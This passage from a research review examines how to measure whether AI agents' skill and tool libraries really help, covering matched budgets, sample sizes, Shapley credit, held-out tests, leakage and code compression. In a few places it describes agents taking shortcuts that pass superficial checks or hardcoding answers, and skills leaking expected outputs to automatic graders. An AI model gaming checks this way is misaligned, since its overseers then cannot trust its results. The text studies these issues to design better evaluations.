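The match was only approximate, because Hajimiri and colleagues controlled the number of steps, not tokens. The agent without a library used fewer tokens than ASI, so the comparison favoured ASI in that respect. But unlike the other systems, the agent had a filter that removed duplicated text from web pages. Some of its lead may come from this filter, which might also improve a library system. On a separate set of office tasks, the agent without a library tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6 percent.

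Extra attempts cannot always replace a good skill. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise a written skill over several rounds, using the results of practice tasks. They compared one attempt using the revised skill against repeated attempts using the original. They counted the repeated attempts as a success if any of them was right, which favours repetition because a real user would not know which answer to choose.

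On SearchQA, a set of factual questions, repeated attempts came within 0.43 percentage points of the revised skill, but on SpreadsheetBench, which asks for changes to spreadsheets, they fell 30.96 points short. One plausible reason is that repetition helps when a model sometimes finds the right method by itself, while a skill can supply a method that the model would rarely find. The budget covers only the use of the skill. Revising it took up to ten rounds, each with about 40 practice tasks and further tasks for checking, and this work becomes small per task only if agents use the skill many times.

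Newer evidence also suggests that libraries of proofs help. *ProofEvolve* (2026) describes a test in which a large Qwen model attempted 744 theorems three times each, with eight related proofs from a library in its prompt. In 351 of these 2,232 attempts, it proved a theorem that it had failed to prove without the library. In 92 percent of these 351 cases, the new proof did not copy a stored proof word for word, so most of any benefit must have come from soft use.

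That figure counts only the gains. A second attempt without the library would also have proved some theorems that the first attempt missed, so not all 351 can be attributed to the library. The system also tried to prove 9,968 other theorems to build the library, and a full comparison of budgets would have to include that work.

### When a gain and extra computing arrive together

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, show that a gain can be hard to interpret without a matched budget. Their system, EVOLVE, reads a record of an AI agent's past or planned actions and judges whether they are safe. It writes small Python programs that check for particular risks, such as a payment to an unverified account, and stores them for later cases.

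To measure the value of these tools, Yang and colleagues froze the library and tested GPT-4o on 252 records with and without it. Accuracy was 15.5 points higher with the library, rising from 62.7 to 78.2 percent. But the version with tools also made an average of 3.24 model calls per record, compared with one for the version without them, and it analysed the risks in a separate step before combining the evidence. A fairer baseline would have used about three calls per record for a similar analysis without stored tools.

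The baseline was very weak. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o without tools labelled 243 of the 252 records unsafe, when only 155 were. Calling every record unsafe would have been 61.5 percent accurate, almost as accurate as GPT-4o was. With the tools, the model labelled 206 records unsafe and missed only two of the unsafe ones. The improvement on these records is real, but the system had built its library from them, and a clearer prompt or a second look might have corrected much of the bias toward "unsafe".

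A smaller ablation in the same paper suggests that reuse contributed much less than 15 points. Yang and colleagues removed the part of EVOLVE that finds stored tools and merges them with new ones, but the system could still write a new tool for each record. Its accuracy fell only from 91 to 89 percent, even though the full system reused tools at an average rate of more than 50 percent. This test used a different model and a wider set of records, so the two results do not show exactly how much of the gain came from reuse.

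An unmatched comparison can still be useful because, as Zhang points out, it correctly measures the effect of switching on the whole package, including its extra computing. That may be all someone needs to know if they need the highest accuracy and can supply the extra computing. A matched comparison tests whether the library is a better use of the same budget than more attempts or more steps. Showing that the stored tools caused the gain requires an ablation that changes only the tools.

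### How many runs a comparison needs

Language models can give different results each time they attempt a task, so two small sets of runs will often differ by chance. Suppose a library raises the true success rate from 60 to 68 percent. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result is

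n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2176) / 0.0064 ≈ 560

The study therefore needs about 560 runs with the library and 560 without it. Running 56 tasks ten times each is not a substitute, because the repeated runs mostly make the result more precise for those 56 tasks.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting an increase in success rate from 60 to 61 percent would take about 37,500 runs in each group. This is the main disadvantage of small ablations. Removing one tool gives the clearest evidence about that tool, but in a large library it may change the overall success rate by a percentage point or less.

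Running the agent with and without the library on the same tasks can reduce the sample size needed, because pairing cancels out differences in task difficulty. The reduction depends on how many tasks change in each direction. If the library turns 8 percent of tasks from failures into successes and causes no new failures, fewer than 100 pairs of runs are enough. If it turns 20 percent of tasks into successes and 12 percent into failures, the net improvement is still 8 percentage points, but the study needs about 390 pairs.

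Some of those changes will be due to chance. Zhang gives the example of a task that an agent solves half the time, with or without the library. If we pair independent runs, one with the library and one without, the agent will fail only with the library in a quarter of pairs, even though the library has no effect. *The Regression Tax* (2026) counts such gains and losses for several skill libraries but runs each task only once per condition. Its totals can show whether a library helped overall, but not how many tasks it made harder.

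Repeating each task a few times does not solve this problem. If an agent attempts each such task three times with the library and three times without it, about 34 percent of the tasks will appear to get worse by chance. Adding more tasks makes that figure more stable but does not bring it closer to the true value of zero.

Researchers can bias even a careful paired test if they afterward keep only the tasks in which the agent used the library. Zhang illustrates this with a library that does nothing and an agent that solves half its tasks. Suppose the agent consults the library only in runs that succeed. The selected runs with the library then all succeed, while independent runs of the same tasks without it succeed half the time, so the library appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing results on all the tasks.

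### Dividing the credit among tools

Removing one tool at a time can give misleading results when tools overlap, as with the two date parsers mentioned earlier. Suppose the parsers are interchangeable, and an agent solves 68 percent of its tasks with either or both of them but only 60 percent with neither. Each parser then scores 0, although together they raise the success rate by 8 percentage points.

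The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared payoff, avoids this result. It averages the gain that each tool brings on arrival over every order in which the tools could join an empty library:

φ(t) = average over all orders of [V(tools before t, plus t) − V(tools before t)]

V is the agent's score with a given set of tools. Two parsers can be added in only two orders. In each order, the first parser added raises the score by 8 points and the second adds nothing, so each parser has a Shapley value of (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

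The opposite problem arises when two tools work only together. If an agent scores 68 percent with both tools and 60 percent with only one or neither, removing either tool costs 8 points. Adding the two losses gives 16 points, twice the real gain. Each tool's Shapley value is again 4, so the values add up to the correct total.

Shapley values are therefore better for sharing out credit than for deciding what to delete. Each tool gets the same value whether the library contains the two interchangeable parsers or the two tools that depend on each other, but deleting one tool is harmless in the first library and lowers performance by 8 points in the second. To decide what to delete, it is better to remove one tool, measure the result and then test the remaining tools again.

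*What Is a Skill Worth?* compares the two methods on the parts of real skills. On four benchmarks, the Shapley-style values summed to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain from the skill's content. The one-at-a-time results summed to between −10 and 4.4 times the gain, with the wrong sign on three of the four benchmarks. Overlap between parts explains some of this error, and noise explains some too, because each sum combined between 16 and 49 uncertain measurements. The close match for the Shapley-style values doesn't show that each part received the right share, because the gains along any one order of the parts always add up to the difference between the first score and the last.

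Tools can also interfere with one another in larger groups, and testing each tool alone cannot detect this. Zhang describes a study of 38 combinations of tasks and models in which every skill written for the task had raised the success rate by at least 4 points. When researchers expanded the library to 202 skills, the success rate fell by 21 points. The study may overstate the fall, because results chosen for being high tend to drop when repeated, and the researchers do not say whether they used fresh runs after choosing the successful skills.

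The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the number of runs they require. *What Is a Skill Worth?* calculates that scoring a skill with 50 parts on 40 tasks would take 40,800 runs, even with only 10 of the possible orders and two ways of removing each part. The paper's method cuts this by more than a factor of ten, mainly by using a small group of tasks for each order and stopping once the score is close to that of the full skill. *SkillShapley* (2026) also develops an approximation that takes less computation, and compares it with exact values. Exact values require a score for every possible subset, and a library of only 10 tools has 1,024 subsets. At 560 runs each, scoring them all would take more than 570,000 runs.

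## Testing tools on tasks their maker had not seen

The answer table did best in the last comparison because it holds the answers to the test tasks. A held-out test removes this advantage. An agent makes its tools on one set of tasks. Researchers then freeze the library and compare results with and without it on a second set, which the agent must not have seen while writing or choosing the tools.

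Freezing the library during the test separates making tools from testing them. If the agent could keep editing its tools, a gain might come from what it learned from the test tasks rather than from the tools it brought to them. Libraries that keep changing need a different test, based on long sequences of tasks.

In the invented example, the agent solves 60 of the 100 fresh tasks without any tool, 68 with the parser, and 60 with either the wrapper or the answer table. The answer table doesn't help here, though it helped the agent solve 12 more of the 30 practised tasks. In a real study, researchers would need more than 100 tasks to be confident of an 8-point gain.

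Some of the experiments described earlier were held-out tests. In one, Voyager used its library on four new tasks in a new Minecraft world. But EVOLVE's 15.5-point gain was measured on the same records the system had used to build its library, so it is weak evidence of how well the tools would work on new records.

### Distances of transfer

Two held-out tests can differ greatly in how far they take a tool from the tasks it was made for. Either the tasks or the user can change:

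| What changes | An example with the invoice parser |
|---|---|
| The instance | The agent reads another invoice in the same format |
| The context | A request to check a supplier's tax payments never mentions invoices |
| The combination | A task needs the parser together with a currency converter |
| The model | A cheaper model calls the parser |
| The agent framework | The same model calls the parser from different software |

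The agent's 100 fresh tasks involve the same company's files, so they mostly test the parser on new instances. The parser might be useless at another company with a different invoice format.

A test that changes only the model or the framework cannot replace a test on new tasks. Another model given the answer table would do very well on the 30 practised tasks, because the stored answers would still be correct.

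### How leakage happens

A test is no longer held out if information about its tasks reaches the library beforehand. The simplest cause is overlap between the test tasks and the tasks used to build the library. Splitting a collection of tasks at random does not always prevent overlap, because many collections contain several versions of the same task. If every version has the same answer, an answer stored in the library will also work in the test.

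A skill can also contain answers while looking like general advice. An audit in *SkillsBench* found a clear case in fix-visual-stability, a task about repairing a web app. One agent inspected the app and wrote a skill, which another agent then used to repair the app. The skill named the faulty components, listed every label that the automatic check would look for, and gave an order in which to make the fixes. Claude Code passed every time with this skill and never passed with a general skill written by people.

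The benchmark's rules are meant to keep such answers out of its human-written skills. They forbid skills from including a task's file names, exact commands, constants or expected outputs. An automated reviewer looks for violations, and then people check the skills.

Less obvious leakage is harder to rule out. The audit also covered the ten tasks with the largest gains from human-written skills. Some of these skills included the exact file format or mathematical property that the automatic check required. Such details are useful to later users who face the same requirement, but may be much less useful when the requirement is different.

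Choosing tools by their test results also causes leakage, even if no tool contains an answer. Suppose researchers test ten useless tools on the same 100 tasks, and an agent has a 60 percent chance of solving each task whichever tool it has. Each tool's score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The best of the ten will score between 67 and 68 percent on average, so it will seem to add more than 7 points.

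*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the tasks into three groups. The system analyzes an agent's successes and failures on the first group and writes several versions of a skill. It tests these on the second group and keeps the best. The researchers then measure that version's effect on the third group, which the system did not use to write or choose it. Across several benchmarks, average accuracy on the third group rose for all eight models, by 3.27 to 10.08 percentage points.

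### Curated and self-generated skills

*SkillsBench* compares agents with no skills, with skills that people selected or wrote (curated skills), and with skills that an agent generated. In the February 2026 version, which covered 84 tasks, curated skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. Self-generated skills lowered the success rate by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations of model and software used to test them.

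Curated skills have continued to raise scores. In a later version of *SkillsBench*, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, they raised the average from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, a gain of 16.6 points. The evaluator Vals AI ran *SkillsBench* on newer models, and at least ten gained between 17.6 and 25.4 points in results updated in November 2026.

One large gain came in a task where agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents usually tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded in 1.9 percent of attempts. The curated skill named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it. Agents with the skill succeeded in 68.5 percent of attempts.

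These gains come from good skills on suitable tasks. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, and its developers chose skills from the top quarter by quality. These skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the developers' scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Each task also comes with its own skills, so an agent does not have to find them in a large library.

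The later version tests self-generated skills more strictly. In February, the agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task itself. In the new procedure, one agent reads the task and inspects its files, but its instructions tell it to write a skill and not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempts the task with that skill. All three combinations of model and software did worse with these skills than with none:

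| Software and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-generated condition is missing a few runs, but counting them as failures would lower these scores by at most about 3 points. Because the procedure changed, these losses are hard to compare with the small loss in February.

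A fresh agent used the skill, but the maker had already seen the same task, so this is not a held-out test. Seeing the task should have made success easier, so the losses are surprising. The researchers examined a few runs, chosen for their extreme results, and found that the skills' content was only part of the problem. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. In one Claude Code task, writing the skill used up the attempt before the second agent had produced anything.

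Some agents did follow the skills, including a bad one. In a task about finding an object's mass from a 3D scan, the skill wrongly gave the units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Two agents ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The error was perhaps understandable, since the benchmark's developers later changed the automatic check to also accept answers based on millimetres.

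### A benchmark where generated skills helped

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillLearnBench* that self-generated skills can help. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, each with two to six instances that differ in details such as input data, numbers or wording. A model receives a task's instructions and one example, called the seed, and writes a skill. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts every instance of the task with that skill.

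The researchers compared four ways of writing skills. One-Shot writes the skill in a single pass. Self Feedback tries the skill and revises it once. Teacher Feedback lets the maker put questions to a second model, which has read the human-written skill and gives hints without revealing it. Skill Creator follows a longer procedure that Anthropic designed, which includes looking for unusual cases and running automatic checks. The results below are for skills written by one of the six models tested:

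| Skills | Share of skills that the agent used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.2% |
| One-Shot | 58.0% | 30.3% |
| Self Feedback | 51.3% | 26.5% |
| Teacher Feedback | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| Skill Creator | 82.8% | 16.7% |
| Human-written | 87.7% | 74.5% |

Of the four sets of skills, the agent used Skill Creator's the most, but they produced the smallest gain. Choosing tools by how often the agent used them would again have meant choosing the wrong ones.

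Zhong and colleagues also express results as the share of the gap that a method closes between no skills and human-written skills:

share of gap closed = (generated − none) / (human-written − none)

For Teacher Feedback in the table, this is (34.0 − 10.2) / (74.5 − 10.2), or 37 percent. The best result for any method and model was about 45 percent. Generated skills helped most on tasks with a clear procedure and sometimes hurt on open-ended ones. Further rounds of revision helped when the model received outside feedback, but not when it relied only on its own judgement.

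This test is closer to a held-out test than SkillsBench's test of self-generated skills, because most of the instances were new to the maker. But the agent seems to have also attempted the seeds, which account for about a fifth of the score. If the skills worked much better on the seeds than on the new instances, their benefit on the new ones would be smaller than the benefit shown in the table.

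### What the 88 percent result measures

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, report a much higher figure. Their agent, MUSE, first attempts tasks from SkillsBench without skills. When an attempt succeeds, MUSE turns the record of it into a skill, then tries the same task five more times with that skill. In the paper's first version, MUSE averaged 87.94 percent on the 35 tasks it had made a skill for. With human-written skills, it averaged 68.40 percent on all 51 tasks in the experiment.

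The first figure comes from the same tasks MUSE used to make the skills, so it does not measure transfer to new tasks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate the gain. Some of the skills also contained file names, directory paths or ranges of numbers from the original attempt, so they might be useless for a similar task with different files.

The two figures also cover different tasks. The 35 tasks exclude the 16 for which MUSE made no skill, most of which were hard for it. Counting those 16 as failures lowers the result from 87.94 to about 60.4 percent. That is still better than the 53.2 percent MUSE scored without skills, but worse than its result with human-written skills.

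A later version of the paper covers 75 tasks and counts every task without a skill as a failure. MUSE made skills for 47 of them. On all 75 tasks, it scored 46.95 percent without skills, 53.42 percent with its own and 59.67 percent with human-written ones. On the 47 tasks alone, it scored higher with its own skills (85.24 percent) than with human-written ones (81.17 percent) or none (74.92 percent).

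The published averages imply that MUSE scored almost exactly zero on the other 28 tasks without skills, and about 24 percent with human-written ones. Its own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve at least sometimes. The human-written skills also helped with tasks it had never solved, which give an agent that learns only from its successes nothing to learn from.

### Why the results differ

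Lack of feedback may help explain the poor results in SkillsBench, but it can't be the whole explanation. The maker in SkillsBench wrote its skills without trying the task or receiving feedback, whereas MUSE started from a successful attempt. But One-Shot in SkillLearnBench also works without feedback, and it raised accuracy by 20 points in the results above. Of SkillLearnBench's 20 tasks, 17 are adapted from SkillsBench.

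The choice of tasks probably matters more. SkillLearnBench includes a task only if an agent without skills succeeds in no more than half of ten trial attempts. Its agent solved 10 percent without skills, so even a rough procedure could help. Lin and colleagues ran the same benchmark with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, in three different agent frameworks. These agents solved 33 to 43 percent of the instances without skills, and their own skills added 1, 4 and 5 percentage points. With 100 instances and one attempt at each, such gains could easily be due to chance. Tasks for which the agents had no skill also counted as failures, so the results may understate the benefit.

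The studies also differ in how an agent learns that a skill exists. MUSE lists the available skills in the agent's prompt at the start of each task. Many of the SkillsBench agents apparently never noticed their skills. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, they do not show how much each difference contributes to the results.

### Transfer to another model or framework

In SkillLearnBench, six models wrote skills for the same user, so the scores can also be used to compare how well the models write skills. Stronger models did not reliably write better skills, so a model's own ability to solve tasks is a poor predictor of how valuable its tools are to others.

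Lin and colleagues tested whether skills transfer between agent frameworks. They gave skills made by MUSE, Claude Code and Codex to a fourth agent, Hermes, which ran on the same model, GPT-5.5. Hermes averaged 37.24 percent on the 75 tasks without skills and 48.02 percent with human-written ones. It averaged 51.90 percent with MUSE's skills and 45.97 percent with Claude Code's. With Codex's skills it averaged 37.01 percent, almost the same as with none, although Codex had made skills for as many tasks as MUSE.

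This is good evidence that MUSE's skills do not depend on its own software. One skill, for example, explains how to tune a car's cruise control and which file format the automatic check requires. On that task, the success rate rose from 40 to 100 percent for MUSE and from 20 to 60 percent for Hermes. But Hermes attempted the same tasks from which MUSE had made its skills, so any answers or file names left in the skills would have helped Hermes too.

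Ma and colleagues report that their skills also transfer between models. This transfer isn't guaranteed, because their system selects skills by how much they help one model. A skill that supplies a step this model often omits may only lengthen the prompt for a model that already includes it.

### Harder tests in SkillEvolBench

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn procedures that work in more demanding tasks. The benchmark has 180 tasks in six areas: repairing code, calling web services, processing data, converting documents, research, and communication and scheduling. Each area has five procedures, and each procedure has six tasks. One procedure is to collect all the results from a web service that returns them one page at a time.

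The agent learns from three of the six tasks. One is a basic version, one needs an extra step, and one looks different but requires the same method. After an attempt, a model receives, in a separate call, a summary of what the agent did and feedback from the automatic checks. The model can then write a new skill, revise an old one or leave the library alone. When the agent has finished the learning tasks for an area, the researchers freeze its library.

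The other three tasks form the held-out test:

- In the context-shift task, the need for the procedure is part of a broader request, so the agent has to recognize that the skill applies.
- The adversarial task offers a shortcut that would pass a superficial check. In the web service example, this might mean collecting only the first page.
- The composition task requires the procedure together with others.

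The checks include hidden tests and an inspection of how the agent worked, which make it harder for an agent to succeed through tricks such as writing a fixed answer into the code.

Lei and colleagues ran ten models, each in one of three agent frameworks. For comparison, they included an agent without skills and one that received summaries of earlier attempts at related tasks, which they call raw trajectories. A library contains both the agent's past experience and the procedure that a model has distilled from it, so the second comparison tests whether the procedure adds anything to the experience.

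The table gives the average success rate on the held-out tasks over the ten models:

| What the agent receives | Held-out tasks solved | Change from no skills |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 34.7% | – |
| Raw trajectories | 37.6% | +2.9 |
| Curated skills, revised after every learning task | 35.5% | +0.8 |
| Own skills, revised after every learning task | 35.1% | +0.4 |
| Curated skills, never revised | 32.2% | −2.4 |
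| Own skills, revised only after failures | 32.1% | −2.6 |
| Skills written before any attempt, never revised | 32.1% | −2.6 |

Raw trajectories did best, and no kind of skill improved the average by even one point. Lei and colleagues conclude that models lose useful details when they turn experience into a procedure. But the differences are small and all ten models attempted the same 90 held-out tasks, so the exact order of the conditions could change with other tasks.

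The researchers also had agents repeat the learning tasks with the finished library. With skills revised only after failures, the average success rate on these tasks was 44.1 percent, versus 40.1 percent without skills. On the held-out tasks, the same libraries lowered the success rate from 34.7 to 32.1 percent. These libraries would have looked useful if the researchers had tested them only on the learning tasks.

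Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern more strongly. Its own skills raised its success rate by 10 points on the repeated learning tasks and lowered it by 5.6 points on the held-out ones.

Most of the average loss came from the adversarial tasks, where success fell from 43.7 to 38.3 percent. It fell by about one point on each of the other two kinds. Perhaps agents with a stored procedure are less likely to notice that a task differs from those they learned on. Results varied a lot between models. A single model's score on each kind of held-out task is based on only 30 examples, so one task changes it by 3.3 points.

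Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the curated skills to test whether agents could use experience to fill them. The skills cover the basic version of each procedure but not the harder versions, so their poor result does not contradict SkillsBench. Revising the skills after every learning task seems to have helped a little, turning a loss of 2.4 points into a gain of 0.8.

Making libraries larger did not reliably help. In one experiment, every revision had to add or update a script, a reference document or another supporting file. Compared with having no skills, the average score was unchanged with curated skills and 1.1 points lower with the agents' own. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 37.8 to 40.0 percent with its larger library, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 35.6 to 27.8 percent.

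The composition tasks in communication and scheduling were too hard to distinguish a good library from a bad one, because no agent in any condition solved any of them. A held-out test is more informative when agents without the library solve some tasks and fail others, because then the results can show both gains and losses.

### Negative transfer

Researchers call it negative transfer when a stored tool makes later performance worse. An average gain can hide this effect. In the later version of *SkillsBench*, curated skills helped overall but lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks.

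The losses on those 13 tasks were small. Each task had 54 attempts with skills and 54 without, and the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four fewer successes. Several tasks had only one fewer. Drops of that size could be due to chance, so 13 is a poor estimate of how many skills are harmful. It could also be too low, because a skill that helps some models and hurts others may still have a positive average effect.

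The benchmark's developers compared individual attempts with and without skills to see what had gone wrong. Some skills prescribed a correct but elaborate method when a simpler one would have worked. Others replaced a good approach that the agent would have taken by itself. Still others relied on specialized software that the agents could not get to work. In each case, the skill gave one method, with no guidance on when to avoid it or what to try if it failed.

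Ma and colleagues check skills for harm before putting them into use. They run the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill, and subtract the number of regressions (successes that become failures) from the number of repairs (failures that become successes). A verification agent examines some cases of each kind, along with some failures that the skill did not fix. It then advises on what to keep, remove, add or emphasize, and a separate agent uses this advice to write the next version. The system uses the final skill only if it passes the check.

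This check can remove a skill that is harmful overall, but it will keep one that causes regressions if its repairs outnumber them. It also protects only against harm that shows up in the tasks used for the check. Running it on SkillEvolBench's learning tasks would have kept the skills that later lowered success on the held-out tasks.

The same kind of skill can help one model and harm another. In *SkillEvolBench*, skills written before any attempt raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on the held-out tasks by 4.4 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 11.1 points. Each model had its own skills, so the difference could come from how the skills were written, how the models used them, or both. Giving each model the other's skills would help separate these two causes.

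## Measuring how much code a library saves its users

A tool can save an agent work on tasks that it would have solved anyway, and a comparison of solved tasks misses that saving. Researchers can look for it in the code that users write with and without the library. The library is also code that an agent had to write and that later agents have to read, so its own length counts as a cost:

saving = Σ length(solution without L) − [length(L) + Σ length(solution with L)]

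Here L is the library, and each sum covers all the tasks. When the saving is positive, the library and the new solutions together are shorter than the old solutions, so the library compresses the solutions.

In the invented example, the parser is 40 lines long and saves 10 lines in each of 12 fresh tasks, so its net saving is 120 − 40 = 80 lines. The wrapper is 3 lines long and shortens nothing, so its net saving is −3. The answer table is 60 lines long and doesn't shorten any fresh solution, so its net saving is −60.

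The result depends on which tasks the sums include, and how many. The parser needs four uses to save at least as many lines as it contains, so it would look wasteful in a test with only three messy invoices. The answer table would look excellent on the practised tasks. If an ordinary solution took 10 lines and a lookup took 1, the 60-line table would shorten those solutions by 270 lines in total.

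The formula also doesn't work for tasks the agent cannot solve without the tool, because there is no tool-free solution to compare against. Leaving such tasks out undervalues tools that make new tasks possible, so some researchers compare users' programs with an expert's solution instead.

### How DreamCoder uses compression

DreamCoder, the early program-writing system with no language model, uses compression to decide what to store. After each round of solving tasks, it looks for the library that makes this total as small as possible:

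length(L) + Σ min length(program for x, rewritten with L)

The sum covers the tasks x that DreamCoder has solved, and the minimum covers different ways to rewrite each program without changing what it does. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest joint description of the model and its data. A program with probability p has length −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. A program that gives wrong outputs has infinite length, so DreamCoder cannot shorten a solution by breaking it.

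Rewriting matters because similar solutions may share very little text. In an example from Ellis and colleagues, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Each originally has its own code for going through the list. DreamCoder finds versions, among roughly 10<sup>14</sup> possible rewritings, that share a function for applying any operation to every item. Storing that function shortens both programs. The system keeps adding whichever piece lowers the total most, until none does.

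Short programs are valuable to DreamCoder because it finds programs by search. With b functions to choose from and d calls in the program, there are roughly b<sup>d</sup> possibilities. With 10 functions and a solution that takes 6 calls, that is a million. If a new function shortens the solution to 4 calls, the number falls to 11<sup>4</sup>, or about 15,000. On a task where the new function doesn't help, it rises to 11<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.8 million. A tool that rarely shortens solutions therefore makes search slower overall, which is the utility problem.

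The researchers compared DreamCoder with systems that added whole solutions to the library without compressing them, much like the answer table. DreamCoder solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. In drawing and tower building it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative system solved more than 60 percent.

### Compressing ordinary code and agents' skills

DreamCoder writes short programs in a small language, while *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary Python. Its system, Librarian, takes three related programs at a time and has a language model propose eight ways to rewrite them with shared functions. It discards any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the originals and keeps the shortest of the rest.

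Librarian measures the length of code by how improbable it is under a language model, so conventional code counts as shorter than cryptic code with the same number of tokens. The researchers chose this measure because the shortest program is often unreadable, as in contests to write the shortest Perl program. Four of the researchers compared 19 pairs of rewrites without seeing the scores. Their preferences matched this measure best, although token count was also a reasonable guide.

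On competition problems, Librarian reduced the total length by 47 percent, and the share of tests passed rose by 6.3 percentage points to 90.7 percent. Programs called each library function about five times on average, but 38 percent of the functions were used only once. Single-use functions can remain because Librarian chooses between whole rewrites, and the shortest rewrite may still contain an unnecessary function.

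Kovačič and colleagues caution that compression may not correlate with reuse, but they have some evidence that compression helps. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 69.9 percent of new drawing problems with libraries that the researchers had chosen by length from five candidates, and 49.3 percent with libraries from an earlier method without this selection step. The problems were very simple, and the test does not separate the benefit of choosing by length from the benefit of having more candidates.

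*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses compression to tidy the library of an agent that works on websites. The system uses records of successful tasks instead of written solutions, and measures how short a program could be and still reproduce each record. After every second round of learning, it merges skills that behave alike, turns repeated sequences of actions into new skills and deletes skills that no recent success used. It accepts a change only if the change reduces the total length without lowering success on a separate set of tasks.

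After five rounds, the library held 181 skills, compared with about 470 without this step. 64 percent of the skills were used in at least two tasks, compared with about 21 percent without the step. The agent's success rate on WebArena was 42.7 percent with the step and 39.6 percent without it, so removing more than half of the library seems to have helped slightly.

The separate check on success matters because a tool can be worth more than the code it saves. A tool for restoring a damaged database might be used once a year and never save as much code as it contains. *SkillZip* (2026) describes a method for shortening written skills, with a rule against deleting a unique instruction just because it never repeats.

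### LibraryDesignBench

DreamCoder searches for the shortest way to use its library, but a language-model agent may overlook a function or use it clumsily. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the programs that agents actually write, using a two-phase benchmark called LibraryDesignBench.

In the first phase, a maker has four hours to write a library without internet access. The specification lists what the library must do and includes two or three example problems, but the maker chooses the functions and their names. One task is to write a Rust library that handles commands, options and help pages for command-line programs.

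In the second phase, three less capable agents from different model families write programs with the finished library. The command-line library has 13 such programs, and each agent makes one attempt at each, with limits of an hour and $2.50. Each agent is instructed to write only a "thin adapter" around the library and to replace every line that a library call could cover.

Each program receives a score between 0 and 100:

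score = 100 × q² × ρ

Here q is the share of tests that the program passes, and ρ is its simplicity compared with a reference program. Experts wrote the reference programs using an established library written by people. Simplicity is the average of four ratios:

ρ = ¼ Σ min{m(reference) / m(program), 1}

The four measures m are the number of lines, the number of branches, a branching score that gives more weight to nested branches, and Halstead volume, which grows with the number of names, values and operators. Because of the cap of 1, a program gains nothing from being smaller than the reference on any measure, which limits the reward for cryptic code.

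For example, suppose the reference has half as many lines as the user's program, 80 percent as many branches, 120 percent as much nested branching and 70 percent as much Halstead volume. The cap reduces the third ratio to 1, so ρ = (0.5 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.7)/4 = 0.75. If the program passes 90 percent of its tests, it scores 100 × 0.81 × 0.75, or about 61.

The benchmark has 15 library tasks and 242 programming problems in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Haskell. Each maker writes three separate libraries for every task, so its result rests on 2,178 programs. The table shows a selection of the results:

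| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score | Users' cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 | $0.10 |
| Human-written | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 | $0.24 |
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 | $0.17 |
| By Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.1% | 62.7 | 47.5 | $0.20 |
| By GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 | $0.16 |
| By DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 | $0.18 |

The share of tests passed hardly differs between conditions, so comparing correctness alone would have shown no benefit from any of these libraries. Nearly all the difference in scores comes from simplicity. Human-written libraries add 12.3 points over no library, before rounding, and Opus 5.5's libraries score another 2.3 points higher.

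DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries scored lower than no library. Harm was most common in Haskell, where agent-written libraries scored lower than no library in about 70 percent of the combinations of maker and task. The agent program that the maker worked in also affected the score. Fable 5.1's libraries scored 47.5 when it worked in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent program, but 39.9 when it worked in Claude Code.

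Users wrote less code with the better libraries but spent more money. One user, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, processed about 3 million tokens per problem without a library and 6.5 million with the human-written one. Each library by Opus 5.5 also cost about $9.60 to make. The shorter programs may save work later for whoever reads or changes them, but the libraries did not save computing in these experiments.

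### Why users write more code than they need

Even with the best libraries, users' programs were much longer than the experts'. Orlanski and colleagues had an agent examine 810 programs that were longer than their references and passed some but not all of their tests. For each program, the agent looked for the smallest change to the library that would have prevented the extra code.

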